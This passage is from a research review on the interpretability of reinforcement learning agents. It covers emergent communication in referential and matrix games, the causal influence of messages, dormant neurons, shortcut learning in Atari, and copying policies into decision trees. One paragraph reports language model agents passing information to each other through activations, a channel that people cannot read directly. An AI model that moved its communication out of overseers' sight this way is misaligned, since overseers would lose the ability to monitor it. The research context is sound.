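Agents that can send messages may develop their own code. Researchers often study this with a referential game, in which a sender describes an object and a receiver has to pick it out from several. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, used a version with two photographs of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knows which one is the target and sends one of 100 symbols, which have no meaning at the start. The receiver sees the photographs in random order and chooses one, and both agents earn a point if the choice is correct.

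Both agents received each photograph as 4,096 numbers from a network already trained to recognise objects. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similarly each agent represented every pair of images. After successful training, these similarities had a correlation of 0.98 between the sender and receiver, but only 0.33 with the similarities in the input. Images of the same kind of thing became less alike, so the agents had not simply learned broader categories. The similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender's representation, while the similarity between a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

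In a second version of the game, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, which should have encouraged the agents to communicate about categories. Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested both groups of agents on random numbers in place of the image features. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Trained on | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
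|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents could do this with one symbol that means "the target has the larger value for feature 7" and another that means "the target has the smaller value". Such a code works for any two inputs, even noise. The sender seemed to compare the two inputs, because its most likely symbol changed for more than 99% of noise pairs when the researchers made the other input the target.

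Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents extracted no information about concepts. This may be too strong, since agents trained on different photographs still succeeded 83% of the time when sender and receiver saw different pictures. Their code must have depended on something two pictures of a beaver share. But the input features already contained such information, so the agents may have learned little about categories on their own. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) makes a related objection, that studies with fixed image features show how messages relate to the input but not how agents learn to see. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) uses a harder game in which the receiver chooses among 128 images, so comparing two is no longer enough.

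### Signalling without listening

The receiver in a referential game needs the message to succeed reliably, but in other games it may be able to decide without it, so an informative message does not prove that the agents are communicating. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change another agent's behaviour.

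Suppose a sender goes left or right equally often, and always sends A before going left and B before going right. The message then carries one bit of information about the sender's action. One receiver goes up 70% of the time after either message. Another goes up 90% of the time after A and 10% after B. The sender signals perfectly in both cases, but only the second receiver's behavior depends on the message.

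The causal test keeps the receiver's observation $o$ fixed, replaces the message $m$ with each alternative, and records the receiver's action probabilities. Lowe and colleagues call the resulting measure the causal influence of communication. For a single observation, it can be written as

$$\text{CIC}(o) = \sum_m p(m) \sum_a \pi(a \mid o, m)\, \log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid o, m)}{\sum_{m'} p(m')\, \pi(a \mid o, m')}$$

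This is 0 for the first receiver and 0.53 bits for the second. Researchers have to compute it separately for each observation and then average the results. A receiver might copy the sender's move in half its games and do the opposite in the other half, depending on the rewards on offer. The message would then determine its action every time, but the correlation between them would disappear when all the games are pooled.

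Lowe and colleagues found signalling without listening in agents that played matrix games, where each of two players picks an action and a table gives their rewards. The table changed every round, and the agents exchanged messages before acting. Messages became informative about the sender's next action, as if the agents had learned to announce their moves. The researchers then trained other agents under altered conditions and measured the mutual information between an agent's message and its own action:

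| Training condition | Two actions each | Eight actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.541 |
| Random messages delivered instead | 0.198 | 0.597 |
| Message layer left untrained | 0.171 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.020 |

The agents signalled just as much when nobody could receive their messages. In the normal setup, the message and action outputs share earlier layers, which learn to separate situations by the best action, so even a random message layer tends to send different messages before different actions. The causal test confirmed that the messages had little effect. Its measure was within 2% of the no-influence value in 89.3% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. The receiver could already predict the sender's move from the reward table, so it had little reason to use the message.

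Setting all messages to zero is a less reliable test because, like zeroing an activation, it may disrupt the network in other ways. Lowe and colleagues warn about this, although their formal definition of positive listening compares a message with a vector of zeros.

Definitions of listening also vary. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts a receiver as listening even when it processes a message and then disregards it. By that definition, finding the message in the receiver's activations with a probe could be evidence of listening.

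Similar problems arise when agents can only watch each other move. Grupen trained three pursuers to catch a faster evader and measured the mutual information between one pursuer's action and another's. It reached 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for other strategies. But it also rose slightly for pursuers programmed to ignore each other, probably because they were all reacting to the same evader. Changing what the pursuers could see gave more convincing evidence. Pursuers that saw their teammates could catch the evader while moving at half its speed. Those trained without seeing their teammates learned fixed roles, each approaching from its own angle, and failed even at 80% of the evader's speed.

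### Recent work

Little mechanistic work from 2025 and 2026 studies agents that learned from reward to cooperate or communicate. *Perspectives For Direct Interpretability In Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) is a research proposal arguing that researchers should explain trained multi-agent networks directly instead of redesigning them. Other work still builds concepts into the network. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), for example, uses labels such as "intention to pick up an onion" to train a network to predict a partner's intentions in a cooking game.

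*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) applies the causal test to learned symbols in a game where only the sender knows the target. The receiver was correct 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled one and 50.0% with none. Replacing the message while keeping the state fixed changed the receiver's action probability by 0.998 on average. The game was designed so that the receiver needed the message, and the paper does not claim that people could understand the symbols.

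Most of the newer causal work concerns language models that exchange activations instead of text. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), sending activations raised the receiver's accuracy on an artificial task from 8.6% to 72.9%, while sending activations from a different example gave 9.3%. When the researchers changed the fact given to the sender, the receiver switched to the matching answer in 72.9% of cases. The message therefore carried the fact itself rather than merely giving the receiver extra computation.

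Language models may also represent characters' beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which probes could separately decode what a character in a story believed and what was true. Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' answers about beliefs. However, the belief representations were sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt, and the models were reading stories about the characters, not playing against them.

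*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents trained by reward in the negotiation game Diplomacy. It uses SAE features to find habits that changed during training, such as asking other players questions to gather intelligence. Of 29 groups of features, 26 significantly helped a language model tell early play from late play. But the features came from running Gemma 3 on transcripts of the games, while the player was a Qwen3 model. The features therefore describe what the player wrote, and the study did not examine the player's own activations.

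## Why reinforcement learning agents are hard to interpret, and what other explanation methods offer

Some of the problems in earlier sections, such as sparse features that nobody can name, would also arise in a network trained on labelled photographs. Others seem to come from reinforcement learning itself, but researchers have rarely checked this by comparing agents with networks trained by supervised learning, where the correct answers are given in advance.

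### Agents collect their own training data

A reinforcement learning agent's network learns only from the states its policy leads it to visit, whereas an image classifier learns from a dataset that people have assembled. *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes a simple case in which an agent moves at random and keeps returning to one starting point, so it collects most of its data near that point. If a probe finds no representation of a distant room in such an agent's network, the agent may never have visited that room.

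A network's representation of a state can depend partly on how the agent has moved around, not just on what the state contains. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested this by changing how an agent collected data and comparing the network's representations of states with its representation of the goal. In a task with four rooms, the representations of states along busy paths became less similar to that of the goal during training, which helped the agent explore. When the agent collected data while heading for random goals instead of a single goal, the representations did not separate in this way and exploration failed.

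An older experiment suggests that features can fit the current policy closely. *Loss is its own Reward* (2016) froze the features of trained agents and used them for other prediction tasks. On most of these tasks, accuracy was over 30% lower than when the whole network was trained on the task, and it was lower still on data from a random policy. The experiment compared the agents with networks trained for each task, so it does not show that reinforcement learning makes features unusually narrow. The frozen features of an image classifier might do just as badly on unfamiliar tasks and images.

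### Shortcuts in narrow environments

In Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle's position roughly indicates the ball's height. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe agents that rely on this paddle to return the ball in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agents appear to be playing sensibly. The shortcut becomes obvious only when someone hides the opponent or changes how it moves.

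Blüml and colleagues changed 17 Atari games, mostly to make them easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one modified version stops all the cars. Every type of agent did worse overall on the modified games, although one type still beat the human benchmark on average. In a separate study, 128 people adapted far better than the agents did. But each person could learn while playing the modified game for 15 minutes, while the agents' weights were fixed, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

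Barez and colleagues point out that supervised networks also learn shortcuts. The shortcuts may therefore come more from narrow training data than from reinforcement learning, which would fit the diversity hypothesis from the CoinRun work. To separate these two causes, researchers would have to train both kinds of network on equally varied data.

### Behaviour over many steps, and search outside the network

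Most mechanistic methods explain one output at a time. According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits in language models trace the computation behind a single token, and behaviour that spans many tokens remains hard to summarise. An agent might turn left to fetch a key it will need 20 steps later, but the circuit for "left" could contain a feature for the corridor and none for the key.

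Interventions are also harder to interpret over many steps because an edit that changes one action also changes what the agent sees next. Later differences in behaviour then reflect both the edit itself and the agent's changed situation. Feeding the network the original observations would separate these effects, but the agent would no longer see the results of its own actions.

Language models that write long answers or use tools raise similar problems, even if they learned only from text, because the difficulty comes from acting in sequence. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful mechanistic explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

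Engines like AlphaZero and Leela are harder still to explain because the search outside the network can override the policy head's top move, as it does on nearly all of Leela's forgotten puzzles. A full explanation of the engine's move therefore has to include the lines the search examined. These are fairly easy to read, since each is a sequence of legal moves with values attached, but the values still come from the network. Most studies of Leela switch off the search, which simplifies the problem but leaves the full engine's choices unexplained.

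### Neurons that stop responding

Training can also leave parts of a network unused. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each neuron a score by comparing its average activation with the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is neuron $i$'s activation on input $x$, and $H$ is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. If three neurons have average activations of 0, 1 and 2, their scores are also 0, 1 and 2, and the first is dormant even at a threshold of zero.

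In agents trained with DQN on Atari games, the share of dormant neurons grew steadily. Sokar and colleagues suspected that moving targets were responsible, because DQN learns partly from its own value estimates, which change as it learns. They tested this on an image classifier, in one of the few direct comparisons with supervised learning. With fixed labels, the share of dormant neurons fell during training. When they periodically reshuffled the labels, it rose, jumping at each reshuffle.

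They also trained agents on a fixed set of recorded games, which removed the effect of agents collecting their own data. Dormant neurons still accumulated, but their number fell when the targets were fixed random values. Moving targets therefore seem to contribute more to dormant neurons than self-collected data does.

Dormant neurons often accompany plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many dormant neurons to imitate a better agent. The network got worse over time, while a new network with random weights kept improving. They also found that regularly resetting dormant neurons improved agents' scores.

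It is less clear whether dormant neurons cause plasticity loss. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) concludes that they could be either a cause or a symptom. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds them in both the policy and value networks of a PPO agent, but argues that a neuron loses its plasticity only if both its output and its gradient are zero. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) says that earlier remedies left open why plasticity loss occurs.

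For interpretability, inactive neurons may even help, because they leave fewer neurons to study. When Sokar and colleagues removed dormant neurons during training, performance did not suffer. A related problem, called rank collapse, could do more harm. To measure it, researchers collect a layer's activations on many states in a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which show how strongly the activations vary along different directions. The effective rank is the smallest $k$ for which

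$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 1-\delta$$

where $d$ is the number of neurons and $\delta$ a small tolerance. If the singular values are 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the effective rank is 2, because the first two make up 90% of the total. Klein and colleagues explain that a network with a low rank may give very different states similar features. A probe would then struggle to tell those states apart.

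Features can also move during training. In the Capture the Flag agent, information about the teammate was first spread over many neurons and later concentrated in one, so a neuron's label at one checkpoint may not fit at the next. None of these studies tested whether dormant neurons or plasticity loss make a network harder to interpret.

### What games make easier

Games also have advantages over language for interpretability research. Because chess has exact rules, a short program can check the label of a chess feature, whereas no such program can decide whether a sentence is sarcastic. Simulators also make it easy to change one thing and see what the agent does. Blüml and colleagues made more than 224 variations of Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory, and the modified games ran about as fast as the originals.

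Game-playing networks can also be small and still play well. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists scale and labour among the main obstacles to mechanistic interpretability, which has mostly worked on small or simplified models. The Sokoban network, for example, was small enough for researchers to inspect every channel by hand.

A comparison of two Go networks is the closest thing to a direct test of whether reinforcement learning makes a strong game-playing network harder to interpret. The probes for commentators' terms did about as well on the self-play network as on the imitation network. This counts against the idea that self-play makes human concepts harder to detect, although the networks also differed in strength and inputs. Researchers could test this better by training the same architecture both ways until the two networks played equally well, then comparing how much of each network's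 play they could explain.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Mechanistic interpretability is one part of explainable reinforcement learning, which also includes methods that don't require examining the network's internals. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and groups methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. It lists 88 works that build policies people can read, 27 of which use decision trees. A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle.

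The best-known method for turning a trained network into a tree is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It repeats these steps:

1. Let the current tree play and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the network plays instead.
2. Ask the network which action it would take in each state, and add the answers to the dataset.
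3. Draw a training set from the dataset, picking important states more often.
4. Fit a new tree to this training set.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. The tree has to play the game itself because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never reach, and the tree must also choose good actions in those states.

VIPER measures a state's importance by the gap between the state's value and the value of its worst action:

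$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Here $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the network's values for states and actions. In a state where two actions are worth 10 and 9.9, the weight is 0.1, and a mistake hardly matters. In a state where they are worth 10 and 0, the weight is 10, so that state is 100 times as likely to be drawn as the first.

In Atari Pong, the original network always won 21–0. VIPER produced a 769-node decision tree that did the same, while DAGGER, an earlier method that treats all mistakes as equally bad, needed 7,967 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents.

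The Pong tree reveals little about how the network plays. The network received images, while the tree received numbers such as the ball's position and velocity and the movement of the agent's own paddle. The inputs that Bastani and colleagues list do not include the opponent's paddle, so the tree could not have revealed the shortcut that Blüml and colleagues describe, even if the network used it.

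A copy can have faults of its own. In a simpler version of Pong, both the network and a 31-node tree copied from it got perfect scores in tests. A program that checked the tree mathematically found that its paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge, a mistake the original network did not make. Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding one node at the top, and the program then proved that the corrected tree never loses.

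Trees also become unreadable when the task is complicated. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes.

### Training a tree from the start

Training the agent as a decision tree from the start avoids the information loss from copying a neural network into a tree. But each test in a tree is either passed or failed, so a tiny change in its threshold usually changes nothing and there is no gradient to learn from. SYMPOL, a method introduced in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024), solves this by having the tree make hard yes-or-no decisions when it acts but treating them as smooth in the training update. The critic remains an ordinary neural network, since only the policy has to be readable.

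SYMPOL's trees had 50.5 nodes on average. The table gives average rewards on three control tasks, where higher is better:

| Policy | CartPole | LunarLander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 241 | −191 |
| SYMPOL tree | 500 | −57 | −323 |
| Tree copied from a network, depth 8 | 476 | −150 | −854 |
| Tree copied from a network, depth 5 | 446 | −197 | −1,251 |

Training the tree directly clearly works better here than copying the network, but on LunarLander the tree still performs far worse than the network. Trees also need inputs that are each meaningful on their own. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) lists images and text among the data that trees handle poorly.

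Marton and colleagues also used a tree to find goal misgeneralization. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small grid world without stepping in lava, and in training the goal and the lava were always in the same places. The agent solved the task every time, but nothing in its tree made it head for the goal. The tree showed that it had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall.

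This suggested that the agent would fail if the layout changed, and it did get stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava. They then trained a new tree on random layouts. It learned to recognise the goal and walk into it, and it solved the changed levels.

Researchers could see the problem in the tree before testing the agent on a new layout, and they would like to be able to do the same with neural networks. This was an easy case, though, because the environment was designed to test for this kind of failure and the agent saw only a few squares around it. Neural networks also failed on the changed levels, but that does not show that they had learned to follow the wall.

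### Rewards, counterfactuals and trajectories

Other methods keep the neural network and explain particular decisions. Reward decomposition splits the value of an action into parts, one for each kind of reward $c$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route or a long one. Its network scores the short route at 9 for the delivery and −6 for the risk of a collision, a total of 3. It scores the long route at 7 and −1, a total of 6. The robot takes the long route because the lower risk outweighs the slower delivery. This breakdown shows what the robot is trading off, but it does not explain how the network arrived at −6 or whether −6 is accurate. The method also requires a reward that divides into meaningful parts.

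A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the agent to choose another action. An example is "the robot would have taken the short route if the corridor had been empty", which researchers can check in a simulator by emptying the corridor. The change has to be realistic, however, and several different changes may lead to the same action. Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are still rare in explainable reinforcement learning.

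Policy summaries show the user a selection of play sequences or critical moments. They can give a good impression of what an agent can do, but the user has to guess why the agent acts as it does, and the examples may not include rare failures.

### When a copy is enough

The approaches answer different questions:

| Approach | Question it answers | Fidelity to the network | Causal support | Labour and scale |
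|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree copied from a network | What rules produce similar behaviour? | Approximate | Complete for the tree, none for the network | Automatic, but trees can become huge |
| Tree trained directly | What rule does this agent follow? | No network to copy | Complete | Automatic, but weaker on some tasks |
| Reward decomposition | Which rewards favour this action? | Uses the agent's own estimates | Shows which estimates decide the choice | Requires separate rewards |
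| Counterfactuals | What change would alter the action? | Tests the real network | Covers inputs, not internal steps | Cheap in a simulator |
| Policy summaries | What does the agent typically do? | Real behaviour, but selected | None | Cheap, but can miss rare cases |
| Mechanistic methods | How does the network compute its action? | Often incomplete | Good if interventions support it | Slow specialist work, mostly on small networks |

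Even a perfect copy of an agent's behaviour may not reveal how the agent works, because different computations can give the same answers. One program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. Both output 5,050, but only the first has a running total that someone could change halfway through. Similarly, a decision tree could reproduce all of Leela's moves without representing the third move of a combination, so testing the tree would not show whether Leela looks ahead.

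The mechanism matters for repairing the network itself or predicting what it will do in situations where nobody has compared it with the copy. Barez and colleagues add that behaviour alone cannot answer some questions, such as whether a model lacks a dangerous ability. They also warn that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, so current methods may not answer these questions either.

A user who plans to run the decision tree instead of the network does not need to know how the network worked. For a version of CartPole, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with one test and two actions that got a perfect score. A program took 1.5 seconds to prove that this tree keeps the pole up for the first ten time steps under a simplified version of the physics. They also measured how far the inputs in Pong could change before the chosen action changed. This took under three seconds per state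 for the 769-node tree. For a neural network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the five states, and had not finished after an hour on the fifth.
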